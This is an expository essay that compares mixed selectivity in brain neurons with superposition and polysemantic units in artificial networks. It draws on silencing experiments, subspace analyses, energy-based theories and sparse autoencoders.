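Pohl, Walker and colleagues, in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, separate several questions that researchers ask about a neural response. Two of them are how much the response reveals about a feature, which they call sensitivity, and how much of the response's variation the feature explains, which they call specificity:

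sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

Here s is the feature and r is the neural response. H measures uncertainty in bits, and I is the number of bits by which knowing either s or r reduces uncertainty about the other.

Suppose the four combinations of picture and task are equally likely and neurons B and C have no noise. There are two possible pictures, so H(s) is 1 bit. The two neurons produce a different pair of rates in each of the four conditions, so H(r) is 2 bits. Because the rates identify the picture perfectly, I is 1 bit. Sensitivity is then 1, and specificity is 0.5 because half of the variation in the rates reflects the task. A mixed population can therefore carry complete information about a variable without being specific to it.

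Neither number measures whether anything else in the brain uses the information, a property Pohl and colleagues call functionality. In their example, someone looks at an apple and decides whether to eat it. Activity in one brain area might reveal whether the apple is ripe only because signals have spilled over from a neighbouring area. Activity in another might reveal ripeness because that area monitors what the person is doing. An area that responds to colour would also seem to track ripeness if all the ripe apples in the experiment were red.

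Information theory adds another reason for caution. As signals pass through a chain of stages, they can lose information about the original stimulus but can't gain it. If a later visual area distinguishes cats from cars using only signals from the eyes, those signals must already contain the distinction. Pohl and colleagues note that sophisticated models can decode object categories from early visual areas. Later areas make the category easier to read out and less dependent on details such as the object's orientation, but successful decoding alone isn't enough to show this.

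*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* reports recordings from 621,733 neurons in 139 mice making visual decisions. Signals about the picture the mice saw appeared briefly in visual areas and then spread to parts of the midbrain and hindbrain. Signals related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere. Probably not all of these areas help produce the movement, and some may only receive a copy of the signal.

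Researchers have to interfere with brain areas to find out which ones matter. Pohl and colleagues give the example of area MT, a visual area whose neurons respond to motion. Electrically stimulating neurons that prefer one direction makes monkeys more likely to report motion in that direction, and damaging the area impairs motion perception in particular.

### Silencing parts of mouse cortex

Researchers can silence a patch of mouse cortex for a second or two with light. They use mice whose inhibitory neurons contain a light-sensitive protein, so blue light makes those neurons fire and suppress the cells around them. They turn the laser on during only some trials, so they can compare trials with and without silencing in the same animal.

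*Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex* describes an experiment on 52 cortical sites. Mice saw pictures on the left and right and chose a side. Silencing a site affected their choices in proportion to how strongly the site encoded the pictures, so in that task, how well the pictures could be decoded from a site was a good guide to how much the mice relied on it to choose.

*Task-Dependent Changes in the Large-Scale Dynamics and Necessity of Cortical Regions* (Pinto, Rajan and colleagues, 2019) compared three tasks in nearly identical surroundings. Mice ran along a three-metre virtual corridor and turned left or right for a reward. The researchers silenced 29 pairs of matching sites across the upper surface of the cortex, one pair at a time.

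| Task | How the mouse knew where to turn | Correct without silencing | Where silencing impaired performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visually guided | A tall marker at the rewarded side stayed visible | 92.7% | Visual areas and, to a lesser extent, medial premotor cortex |
| Memory-guided | The marker vanished for the last metre | 73.2% | All 29 pairs of sites |
| Towers | More towers had appeared briefly on the rewarded side | 69.3% | All 29 pairs of sites |

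Pinto and colleagues also imaged the cortex during the visually guided and towers tasks, and activity built up across nearly all of it in both. So in the visually guided task, most of the active cortex was not necessary, at least when silenced one patch at a time. Those patches may still have contributed, because if two areas can each do a job, silencing either one alone will have no effect.

A simpler explanation for the widespread effects in the harder tasks could be that any disturbance impairs performance on a difficult task more than on an easy one. The size of the effects was closely related to task difficulty (a correlation of 0.88). The light could also have silenced more tissue than intended, since each patch had a radius of about 1.5 to 2 millimetres.

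Pinto and colleagues have partial answers to both objections. When they used much weaker light, silencing still had widespread effects in the towers task, and even at the weakest setting the map of effects did not resemble the one for the visually guided task. The effects also differed between areas. For example, silencing frontal areas during the towers task made mice favour one side, while silencing areas further back did so much less. This would be surprising if silencing had only distracted the mice. But silencing one area can disrupt others that depend on its signals, so the results don't establish what each area does.

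A follow-up, *Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex*, used briefer silencing and found more specific differences between areas. The areas differed in how far back silencing disrupted the mice's use of the towers they had passed.

Pinto and colleagues also trained an artificial network with two modules of 500 units each to do versions of the visually guided and towers tasks, using the same connections for both. When they switched off random units, performance fell more in the towers task, as it did in the mice. They attribute this to redundancy, since the units' activity was more alike in the easier task and losing some of them did little harm. A circuit can therefore look localised in one task and distributed in another without any change in its wiring.

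Not every demanding task requires all of the cortex equally. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes a similar silencing experiment, in which mice in a maze had to compare a remembered cue with a new one. Silencing visual, posterior parietal and retrosplenial cortex, all towards the back of the brain, impaired performance most. Silencing motor, premotor and touch areas had much smaller effects. The task therefore depended on some regions more than others, even though mixed neurons were important in it.

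Other experiments have found sharp differences over short distances. In *Contextual gating of whisker-evoked responses by frontal cortex*, mice licked a spout after feeling a touch on their whiskers. Silencing the whisker area of primary touch cortex reduced licking by 38%, while silencing the forepaw area, about a millimetre away, had no significant effect.

There is similar evidence that parts are separable. *Retrosplenial cortex enables context-dependent goal-directed sensorimotor transformation* describes mice that licked in response to sounds and, in some contexts, to whisker touches. Silencing auditory cortex reduced licking after sounds, and silencing the whisker areas reduced licking after touches. This is like a double dissociation in brain-damaged patients, except that the experimenters chose where the disruption occurred and could reverse it. Silencing premotor areas at the front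 of the brain reduced licking in both cases, so the two abilities rely on different sensory areas but share premotor areas.

These experiments can't show whether movement signals breach the encapsulation of vision, because the laser silences everything in a patch, including the visual signals. To find out, researchers would need to remove only the movement signals.

### Neural reuse

Some scientists accept that neurons and regions serve several functions but deny that the brain is therefore unstructured. The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson developed a version of this view in *Neural reuse* (2010). He argued that evolution and learning often give existing circuits new uses, usually without removing the old ones.

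A circuit that compares two quantities might originally help an animal judge which of two sounds is louder, and later which of two branches has more fruit. The circuit always does the same kind of work, so it is specialised in one sense, but it isn't domain-specific. An ability consists of a combination of circuits, most of which also contribute to other abilities.

Neural reuse makes mixed selectivity unsurprising, because a cell in a shared circuit should respond during several tasks. Unlike the view that each ability has its own module, it also predicts that damage to one circuit should impair several abilities, which may seem unrelated. For example, silencing premotor cortex impaired responses to both sounds and touches. Neural reuse is compatible with Carruthers's later version of massive modularity, which allows modules to share parts.

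The language network is harder to explain by reuse. The regions that Fedorenko and colleagues studied responded weakly or not at all to arithmetic and music, so some networks in the adult brain seem to be specialized for one kind of task, whatever the circuits they evolved from did. Also, unless researchers can determine independently what a circuit does, they can call any region that is active in several tasks "reused", and the theory would fit almost any result.

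### Separate directions in one population

Neurons that all take part in several functions can also have structure in their joint activity. A population can represent different variables along separate directions of its activity, as Mante and colleagues found in prefrontal cortex. Neuroscientists call one such direction, or a small set of them, a subspace.

Tang, Herikstad and colleagues (2020), in *Minimally dependent activity subspaces for working memory and motor preparation*, found such an arrangement in the lateral prefrontal cortex of monkeys. One subspace carried information about what the monkey was remembering, and another, almost independent of the first, carried information about the movement the monkey was preparing. Both subspaces carried less information when the monkeys made mistakes. This makes it more likely that the brain uses these subspaces, but the evidence is still correlational.

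In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) asked whether the brain uses the same subspaces in different tasks. Two monkeys looked at objects that varied in colour and shape, and answered with an eye movement. In the shape task, they judged the shape and looked towards a target on one diagonal of the screen. In the colour task, they judged the colour and used the other diagonal. A third task combined the colour judgement with the shape task's diagonal. Nothing on the screen showed which task was in force, so the monkeys had to work it out from their rewards.

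In all five brain areas the researchers recorded, individual neurons mixed several variables, but the lateral prefrontal population still had an orderly arrangement. A readout trained to tell red from green in the colour task also worked in the combined task, although the monkeys were making different eye movements. A readout trained to identify the direction of the eye movement in the shape task worked in the combined task too. On each trial, the colour signal came first and predicted the strength of the movement signal that followed.

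The monkeys' belief about the task seemed to control which subspace mattered. When the combined task began after the monkeys had last used that diagonal for the shape task, they gradually learned that colour was now relevant. Readout accuracy for colour rose from 64% to 69%, while accuracy for shape fell from 53% to 49%, about chance. These changes are small, but their direction is consistent with the brain strengthening the useful signal and suppressing the other.

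Prefrontal cortex used the same colour subspace in both tasks, while the parietal, temporal and frontal eye field areas did so more weakly and later. The striatum showed no significant sharing of the colour subspace, although a readout could identify the colour there in each task separately. The eye-movement subspace was common to all five areas. So this experiment is evidence for regional specialisation as well as for mixed neurons, because the regions differed in how they organised information that all of them had.

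Tafazoli and colleagues conclude that the brain can build a task by linking reusable components, in this case a colour judgement and an eye movement. That is close to Anderson's idea, with subspaces in place of circuits. But the monkeys had practised for months, and there were only three tasks. Like Rigotti and colleagues, Tafazoli and colleagues also built artificial populations by combining cells from different recording sessions.

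*Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* reports that animals comparing pairs of tones performed better when the subspaces for different memory periods overlapped more in medial prefrontal cortex. Overlap in posterior parietal cortex had no such relationship with performance. The shared subspace was absent during a passive task, so it was not just an automatic response to the tones.

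A subspace could be a module in a loose sense. It can have its own function, and it has something like encapsulation because a later area that reads only that subspace is unaffected by activity in the others. But this separation depends on the weights the later area gives each neuron. If learning changes those weights, information that had no effect on the area can start to affect it. Subspaces that share the same neurons also can't be separated the way auditory cortex and the whisker areas can, because killing or silencing those neurons would disrupt both subspaces.

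Whether the brain treats these subspaces as separate is therefore still an open question. To find out, researchers would need to shift a population's activity along only one direction, such as the one for colour, and check whether only the colour judgement changed. Silencing a patch of cortex can't change activity that selectively.

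## Why would some circuits specialise and others mix?

Proposed reasons why neurons specialise in some circuits and mix variables in others include the need to save wiring and energy, a shortage of neurons or connections, the way variables occur together in an animal's surroundings, and the need to switch between tasks. All of these act on a living brain at once, so most tests use artificial networks, where researchers can change one factor at a time.

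### Wiring and scarce resources

Nerve fibres take up space and use energy, so placing neurons that exchange many signals close together saves both. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, cite evidence that the brain keeps the total length of its wiring close to the minimum. It also has some long-range connections despite the extra space and energy they use, presumably because they let distant regions share information. According to Cook (2025), Finzi and colleagues (2023) found that spatial constraints caused separate pathways to form in artificial vision networks.

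The need to limit wiring could explain why the brain has densely linked groups of regions, but it doesn't follow that each group has its own job. Béna and Goodman tested whether such groups specialise, using networks made of two groups of 25 units. Units were densely connected within each group, and p, the fraction of possible connections present between the groups, was varied. Each group saw its own picture of a handwritten digit. The correct answer depended on the digits and on whether one was odd and the other even, so each group had to recognise its own digit but only needed to know whether the other was odd or even.

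For these networks, the modularity score Q has a simple form:

Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

Q is 0 when every possible connection is present and approaches 0.5 as the connections between the groups disappear. A score of 0.4 corresponds to a p of about 0.11, or roughly 70 of the 625 possible connections between the groups.

The researchers measured specialisation in three ways. They trained another network to read the digits from each group's activity, switched off one group at a time, and compared a group's activity across trials that shared one digit. All three measures showed only weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4, and rose sharply only when the groups were almost disconnected. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* reaches a similar result from theory. Building a network out of modules guarantees that its parts can be recombined, but not that each part will specialise.

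A shortage of resources made specialisation more likely. When both groups received both digits, group size mattered most, and the groups specialised once they were too small for either to recognise both digits alone. The number of connections between the groups mattered most when each received only its own digit.

Specialisation also depended on the inputs. The groups specialised less when the two digits were often the same, because identifying one digit then gave a lot of information about the other. They specialised more when one group received digits and the other received letters.

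Béna and Goodman used tiny networks and a task they had designed to split neatly in two. The weak specialisation is more striking because a real task is unlikely to divide so cleanly. But this setup also means that the level of Q at which specialisation appeared can't be carried over to the brain.

### Energy and the range of the variables

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out mathematically when giving each variable its own neurons saves energy. In their basic model, firing rates can't be negative, a linear readout must recover every variable exactly, and the network must use as little energy as possible. The energy is the sum of the squared firing rates, plus a penalty for strong connections.

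The result depends on the baseline rate that each neuron needs. If two variables each range from −1 to 1, a neuron that represents only one of them needs a baseline of 1 to keep its rate from going below zero. A neuron that adds them together needs a baseline of 2 if both can be −1 at the same time, and a smaller baseline if they can't.

For example, suppose x and y both range from −1 to 1. A pure pair of neurons fires at rates x + 1 and y + 1. A mixed pair represents the sum and the difference, so it fires at rates 0.71(x + y) and 0.71(x − y), each with a baseline added. The factor 0.71 makes the connections in both pairs use the same energy, so the pairs differ only in the energy they use for firing. The table gives the average squared rate, summed over both neurons, when the listed combinations of x and y are equally common.

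| Combinations of x and y that occur | Pure baseline | Pure energy | Mixed baseline | Mixed energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 1 | 4 | 1.41 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 1 | 3 | 0.71 | 2 |

In the first row, x and y are sometimes both −1, so the mixed neurons need a high baseline and the pure pair uses less energy. In the second row, x and y never reach their extremes together, so the mixed neurons need only half the baseline and use less energy than the pure pair.

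In general, the network gives each variable its own neurons if the variables' extreme values occur in every combination, and mixes them if enough of those combinations are missing. The exact condition also depends on how strongly the variables are correlated, but correlation alone doesn't necessarily cause mixing. If hot days are usually bright, the network should still represent heat and brightness separately, as long as there are some hot dark days and some cold bright ones.

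In one simulation, removing a single data point changed the best solution from separate neurons to mixed ones. The solution was this sensitive partly because the readout had to recover every value exactly. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed small errors, the network ignored very rare combinations.

In more realistic trained networks, with nonlinear units, removing the extreme combinations caused much more mixing than other changes that made the variables equally dependent on each other, such as removing combinations from the middle of the range. Béna and Goodman's experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations, because making the digits match more often increased the correlation between them, and when they always match, most combinations are also missing.

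Johnston and colleagues also started from energy use, but concluded that mixing is usually more efficient. The results differ because the two models treat noise differently. Johnston's model neurons were noisy, and mixing kept their activity patterns further apart for the same energy. Dorrell and colleagues left out noise, and list it as something future versions of the theory should include. So neither result shows that saving energy, by itself, favours specialisation or mixing.

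Some evidence for the theory comes from grid cells in entorhinal cortex. In 2019, Butler and colleagues reported that rewards rotated the cells' firing patterns, but that the cells still represented only position. Boccara and colleagues reported the same year that the patterns shifted towards the rewards, so the cells mixed reward with position.

Dorrell and colleagues point out that Butler's animals sometimes searched for rewards in random places, so every combination of position and reward was possible. Boccara's team kept the possible reward locations fixed for a whole day, which ruled out many combinations. When Dorrell's team trained networks on simulated rooms, separate neurons encoded reward and position until the rewards were in fixed places in every room.

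The theory fits both experiments well, but they were published before it, so it explains a known difference and hasn't yet predicted a new one. A stricter test would remove some of the combinations and change nothing else about the task.

The same theory gives another reason for caution about neurons that look mixed. In one simulation, an animal kept track of three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron followed just one object. To an experimenter who knew about only two of the objects, the neurons that followed the third seemed to respond to both of the known ones. Dorrell and colleagues suspect that this explains some reports of mixed selectivity in entorhinal cortex, though they accept that many cells there probably are mixed.

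Grid cells also come in groups, each with its own spacing between the places where its cells fire. Dorrell and colleagues explain these groups by the same energy saving. MIT's *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* describes a rival model by Ila Fiete, in which cell properties vary gradually across the tissue and interactions between neighbouring cells turn this gradual change into sharp steps. Fiete's model predicts that there may be no gene or cell property that changes abruptly at the border between groups, so finding one would count against it.

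### Switching between rules

Some tasks require an animal to respond to the same thing in different ways at different times. In the experiment by Mante and colleagues, for example, the monkeys had to judge either the colour or the motion of the same dots, depending on a cue.

Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues (2021), in *The role of population structure in computations through neural dynamics*, studied how recurrent networks, whose units send signals back to one another, solve tasks like those neuroscientists give animals. Several tasks needed only a single population with no distinct groups, though some of these required activity in more dimensions. But when the network had to change how it responded to its inputs, it needed several groups.

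Dubreuil and colleagues attribute the difference to gain, which is how strongly a unit's output changes when its input changes. If one group of units responds mainly to motion and another mainly to colour, a cue can lower the gain of the colour group so that the decision depends mainly on motion. If every unit responded to a similar blend of motion and colour, lowering the gain would weaken both signals together, so the cue couldn't select one.

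This seems to conflict with the example of the mouse and the fruit, in which one neuron with nonlinear mixed selectivity was enough for a readout to follow the matching rule. But in that example the neuron's response was given, while the networks had the harder problem of producing the right responses through their own connections. The result also comes from networks trained in a particular way, so it doesn't prove that a brain without distinct groups couldn't switch rules.

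The theory could help explain why neuroscientists have found groups of neurons in some experiments but not in others, since some tasks may not need them. Some supporting evidence comes from animals that compared pairs of tones, where the right response to the second tone depends on the first. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* reports that the response profiles of neurons in their medial prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex were not randomly distributed (ePAIRS test, p < 0.001).

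Raposo's team, by contrast, found no groups in the parietal cortex of rats making decisions. The difference in tasks might explain this, but so might many other differences between the experiments. Dubreuil and colleagues predicted the effects of silencing neurons in particular tasks. The clearest test would be to record from the same region during a task that needs groups and one that doesn't, then silence one group at a time.

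### Networks that learn many tasks

An animal uses one brain for many tasks, so a network trained on a single task may be a poor guide to how the brain's circuits are organised. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (2019), Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained each recurrent network on 20 tasks that involved memory, decisions, categories and holding back a response. After training, the units could form clusters that specialised in different mental processes. A network could also perform one task by combining the instructions for others.

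When Yang's team trained the networks on the tasks one after another rather than all at once, using a method that protects earlier learning, the units were more mixed and more like neurons recorded from prefrontal cortex. Learning many tasks therefore does not always produce clusters. Animals also usually learn laboratory tasks one at a time, which may partly explain why their neurons look more mixed than the units in networks that learn everything together.

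*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* gives an example of how reusable parts would help. Someone who has learned to look towards a cue, and separately to do the opposite of an instruction, could combine the two skills to look away from the cue without learning the task from scratch.

Networks trained to make economic choices developed both shared and specialised parts. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) trained 20 networks of 256 units by rewarding good choices. As in the brain, each unit either excited or inhibited the others. The networks learned five tasks. The simplest was a choice between different amounts of two goods. Three others added uncertain rewards, bundles of goods or a third option. The last showed the offers one at a time, so the network had to remember the first.

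The researchers compared how well different variables, such as the value of an offer and the final choice, explained each unit's activity. Mixing was widespread among the units that responded to the task. But the strongly selective units, for which a single variable explained at least half of the variation, fell into groups that mostly followed one variable each. Both patterns can therefore exist in one circuit, and a study can find either depending on which units it includes.

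Part of this grouping may come from the selection rule. If two variables are unrelated, the shares of a unit's variation they explain can't add up to more than 100%. If a unit passes the test because one variable explains 70% of its variation, the other can explain at most 30%, and a unit with 45% explained by each fails. So the rule removes most units that follow both variables equally. This concern is weaker for correlated variables, and some variables in these tasks were correlated.

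The evidence for units that specialise by task is better, because the researchers also tested what the units did by silencing them. They sorted the units by how much their activity varied in each task, and found one cluster that was active in every task, one for the choice among three goods and one for the offers shown in sequence. Silencing either of the last two clusters mainly impaired the corresponding task, while silencing the shared cluster severely impaired all five tasks.

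Practice on simple tasks also reduced the number of trials the networks needed to learn harder ones, as expected if they were reusing what they had learned. Tafazoli and colleagues found evidence of reuse in monkeys too, whose brains used the same colour subspace in two tasks. The reusable parts in that study were directions of activity, not necessarily separate clusters of cells.

Battista and colleagues' networks also reproduced several known features of the monkey orbitofrontal cortex, including neurons that represent the value of an offer, the value of the chosen option and the choice itself. Reproducing known results is weaker evidence than predicting new ones. Silencing units that fire less as value rises made the networks choose less accurately, and the researchers suggest testing this new prediction in animals by silencing such neurons with light.

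### Random connections and learning

Mixing may also need no special cause, since random connections between neurons produce it. Grace Lindsay and colleagues (2017), in *Hebbian Learning in a Random Network Captures Selectivity Properties of the Prefrontal Cortex*, tested whether random connections alone could explain recordings from macaques doing a complex task.

The real neurons had more mixed selectivity than the model with random connections, and their responses had more structure. The model matched the data better after Lindsay's team added Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connections between cells that are active together. If a cell happens to receive strong signals about one object and one task, it fires most when the two occur together. Learning then strengthens those connections further, and the cell's preference for that combination grows. The learning rule does not need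 information about which combinations will be useful.

The model predicts that neurons will become more mixed as an animal learns. Dang and colleagues' recordings from before and after training only partly support this, because nonlinear mixing rose in one task but not in another.

Random connections could also contribute to the fall in clustering from sensory to higher areas of mouse cortex, because they would blur any groups in the signals a region receives.

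## Is the mixing seen in brains the same as the mixing seen in artificial networks?

Many units in artificial networks respond to several things at once, as many prefrontal neurons do. Interpretability researchers usually explain this by a shortage of units, which forces features to share them. Neuroscientists who study mixed selectivity usually explain it by the extra decisions that mixing makes possible. The two explanations describe different kinds of code, though both kinds make single units hard to label.

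### Features and polysemantic neurons

A feature is a property of the input that an artificial network represents, such as a curve in a picture or the fact that a text is in French. Interpretability researchers usually take each feature to be a direction in the network's activity, much as colour and motion had their own directions in the prefrontal recordings of Mante and colleagues. On this view, a layer's activity is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

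Some units in artificial networks come close to representing a single feature, which makes them easier to understand. Curve detectors in image networks are an example. Other units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reported that single-feature units seem rare in large language models. It attributed this to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions.

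The current account of superposition comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), but the idea is older. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that it resembles population codes in neuroscience and compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from few measurements. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that in 1981 Geoffrey Hinton discussed units that respond to several features. *Toy Models of Superposition* added a clear demonstration in networks so small that the researchers knew every feature.

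*Toy Models of Superposition* acknowledges that "feature" is hard to define. It uses the word to mean a property that a sufficiently large network would represent with a neuron of its own.

### Five features in two units

Elhage and colleagues gave each network a list of numbers, one per feature. The network passed the list through a smaller layer and then tried to reconstruct it:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

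Here x is the list of features, each column of W is the direction that stores one feature, and b is a set of adjustable constants. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero.

With five features and two units in the smaller layer, the network stored only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When the features were rare, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

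Each direction is then 72 degrees from its two neighbours and 144 degrees from the other two. If the directions have length 1, the overlap between two of them is the cosine of the angle, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the others. When the five features appear one at a time, the first unit's activity is 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The unit responds to all five features, so it can't be accurately labelled with just one.

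To read out a feature, the network multiplies each unit's activity by that unit's entry in the feature's direction and adds up the products. It then subtracts a threshold, here 0.31, and sets any negative result to zero. The table shows the results when every feature present has strength 1.

| Features present | Totals for features 1 to 5 | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
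| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

The readout identifies a single feature correctly, though the threshold reduces the recovered strength to 0.69. It also works when two neighbouring features are present together. But when features 1 and 3 are present together, its output contains only feature 2, which is not present in the input. No readout could fix this, because features 1 and 3 together produce the same activity as feature 2 alone at a strength of 0.62.

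Five of the ten pairs fail in this way, so the code works only if features rarely occur together. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, about one input in 1,000 contains two or more features. If each is present in half of inputs, 81% contain two or more.

The threshold is essential, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows with an example of two features sharing a single unit. One feature raises the unit's activity by 1 and the other lowers it by 1. A readout with a ReLU can treat positive activity as the first feature and negative activity as the second, so it fails only when both are present. If each is present with probability p, the average squared error is 2p². Storing only one feature gives an error of p, so sharing the unit is better whenever p is below one half. A purely linear readout, by contrast,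 can explain at most half of the variation in either feature, however rare they are.

The pentagon may be less important than the principle of superposition. No other arrangement of five directions of length 1 in two dimensions has a smaller total of squared overlaps. But the forum post *alternative models of superposition* describes networks that fit dozens of features into two dimensions after a change in how training scored their errors, though its writers say they are not confident in their findings. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the researchers expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less certain about the geometry.

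### Compression and expansion

Superposition stores many features in fewer units, whereas nonlinear mixed selectivity typically uses more neurons than there are variables. In the fruit example, two neurons already carried all the information, and the third was needed only so that a linear readout could apply the matching rule.

| | Superposition | Nonlinear mixed selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | Fewer than the features | More than the variables |
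| Inputs | Most features are absent at any moment | Every variable has a value on every trial |
| Response of a unit | In the toy model, a weighted sum of features | Depends on combinations of variables |
| Readout | Needs a threshold to remove interference | Can be linear |
| Benefit | More features stored | More decisions possible |

The two units in the pentagon have what neuroscientists call linear mixed selectivity, which does not let a linear readout implement any more rules than it could without mixing. The similarity between a polysemantic unit and a neuron with nonlinear mixed selectivity is therefore partly superficial.

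Shi and colleagues similarly distinguish the proposed advantage of mixed selectivity, which concerns the dimensionality of a population's activity across task conditions, from superposition, which concerns how many features a layer of fixed size can store and recover. For example, the enlarged prefrontal population in Rigotti and colleagues' memory task had enough neurons to represent the task's 24 conditions.

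The two codes also have different drawbacks. Shi and colleagues describe a 2015 analysis in which Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma studied neurons that respond to an average of two stimuli. Mixing made it harder to recover the separate stimuli, and in their simulations it did more harm than halving the strength of the neurons' responses. Orhan and Ma suggested that mixing may suit tasks that require some function of the stimuli rather than the stimuli themselves. The matching rule is one such task.

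Transformers, the networks behind current language models, both expand and compress, so it would be too simple to say that brains expand and artificial networks compress. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a typical transformer contains blocks that temporarily spread activity over many more units, and researchers have recently found that representations there are easier to interpret.

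Brains could also use both superposition and expansion. A patch of prefrontal cortex could have far more neurons than any laboratory task has variables, but fewer neurons than there are things the animal knows. It could then use superposition to store what the animal has learned over its life and expansion to handle the current task. Recordings from a few hundred neurons during one task can't test this.

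### Other reasons why units are polysemantic

A unit can be polysemantic without any superposition. The imaginary neurons B and C both respond to the picture and the task, but the two variables lie along directions at right angles, so neither interferes with the other. There are as many neurons as variables, so the code doesn't need to compress anything. Shi and colleagues give a similar example. They start with one feature per unit and rotate the code by 45 degrees. Each unit then responds to both features, but no information is lost and the features' directions stay at right angles.

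Chance is another possible cause. Shi and colleagues describe work by Victor Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who studied networks with enough units for every feature to have its own. Random starting values could still place several features in the same unit, and training sometimes kept them there. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) points out that even an untrained network can contain polysemantic units. Similarly, random connections produce some mixed selectivity in models of prefrontal cortex.

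For these reasons, Barez and colleagues call superposition "a hypothesis, not an established fact" in large language models. The hypothesis would explain why polysemantic units are so common, and it has held up in small networks, but polysemantic units alone don't confirm it. Researchers also need to show that the features outnumber the units and that the network can recover them.

Dividing a small network into parts can reduce superposition. A mixture-of-experts network contains several smaller networks, called experts, and sends each input to only some of them. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) compared an undivided network, which had 20 units for 100 features, with networks that split the same 20 units among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The more experts there were, the fewer features each unit stored. The undivided network reconstructed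 its inputs more accurately, but by a smaller margin when there were more experts.

### Dedicated neurons and comparisons between systems

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, treat the two kinds of mixing as more closely related. They say that superposition typically produces mixed selectivity, and they cite findings of mixed selectivity in brains, including those of Rigotti and colleagues, as evidence that brains use superposition. This evidence is weak, because neurons can mix variables for the other reasons above.

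They also give a partial argument against their own assumption. Some cells in the visual system respond to the same features in different individuals and even different species. Their examples range from cells in V1, the primary visual area, to cells that respond to faces. They take this to suggest that the brain reliably gives some prominent features dedicated neurons.

That is compatible with superposition elsewhere. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the most important features often had their own dimension, while less important ones shared dimensions. Faces are important to primates, so they might get dedicated neurons for a similar reason. But face cells may also respond to things nobody has tested.

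Liu and colleagues were mainly interested in how researchers compare two brains, two networks, or a brain and a network. A common method records each system's responses to the same inputs and scores how closely the systems match in which inputs produce similar activity. This score can mislead if the systems use superposition, because it depends on how each system packs its features as well as on which features it has.

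They calculated the expected score for two systems that have the same features but represent them in independent random directions. If each system has m neurons and n features, and n is much larger than m, the score is about m/n. With 50 neurons and 1,000 features, it would be about 0.05, although the systems represent the same things. Two systems that share only some of their features can score higher than two with identical features, if the identical pair has more features per neuron.

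The calculation assumes that the features are unrelated, but real features are related. Liu and colleagues tested the idea on pairs of image networks. In most cases, the networks looked more alike after the researchers separated the features with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. They did not test brain recordings, and say it is an open question whether the result would hold for brains.

### Sparse autoencoders

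A sparse autoencoder is a small artificial network that researchers train on the activity of a layer in a larger one. It learns to approximate each pattern of activity as a combination of a few directions from a list that has more directions than the layer has units. Researchers don't specify the features in advance, so the autoencoder learns the directions from the activity itself.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the usual training goal, which is to make the average of this quantity as small as possible:

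(difference between x and its reconstruction)² + λ × (sum of the strengths of the directions used)

Here x is the pattern of activity. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalises using many directions at once or using them strongly. The researcher sets λ, and a higher value makes the autoencoder use fewer directions.

In the pentagon, an autoencoder would receive only the activity of the two units. If features nearly always appeared one at a time, the points would lie along five lines from the centre, and five directions would describe them with only one active at a time. Two directions at right angles could describe the points equally accurately, but both would usually have to be active, so the penalty favours the five real features.

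In language models, the directions often correspond to recognisable things, such as particular words or grammatical structures. Barez and colleagues report that many are much easier to label than single units, and that changing the activity along some of them changes what the model does. But there are several reasons for caution:

- Autoencoders can find interpretable directions even when there is no superposition, so finding them is not evidence for it.
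- Autoencoders trained on the same data can find different features, and may split one feature into several.
- According to Shi and colleagues, autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

The mathematics behind this tool comes partly from neuroscience. Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed sparse coding in the 1990s, and in 1997 they asked whether V1 uses more directions than it needs. By 2025, researchers had begun to apply the newer tools to brain data.

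*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder inside a transformer trained on recordings from the visual cortex of 256 mice. The project was motivated by the difficulty of finding patterns that mean the same thing in different animals, since neural recordings have nothing like a vocabulary of words. The autoencoder breaks down the transformer's activity, so the features it finds are primarily features of the transformer. Researchers would need further tests to show that the mice's neurons use them.

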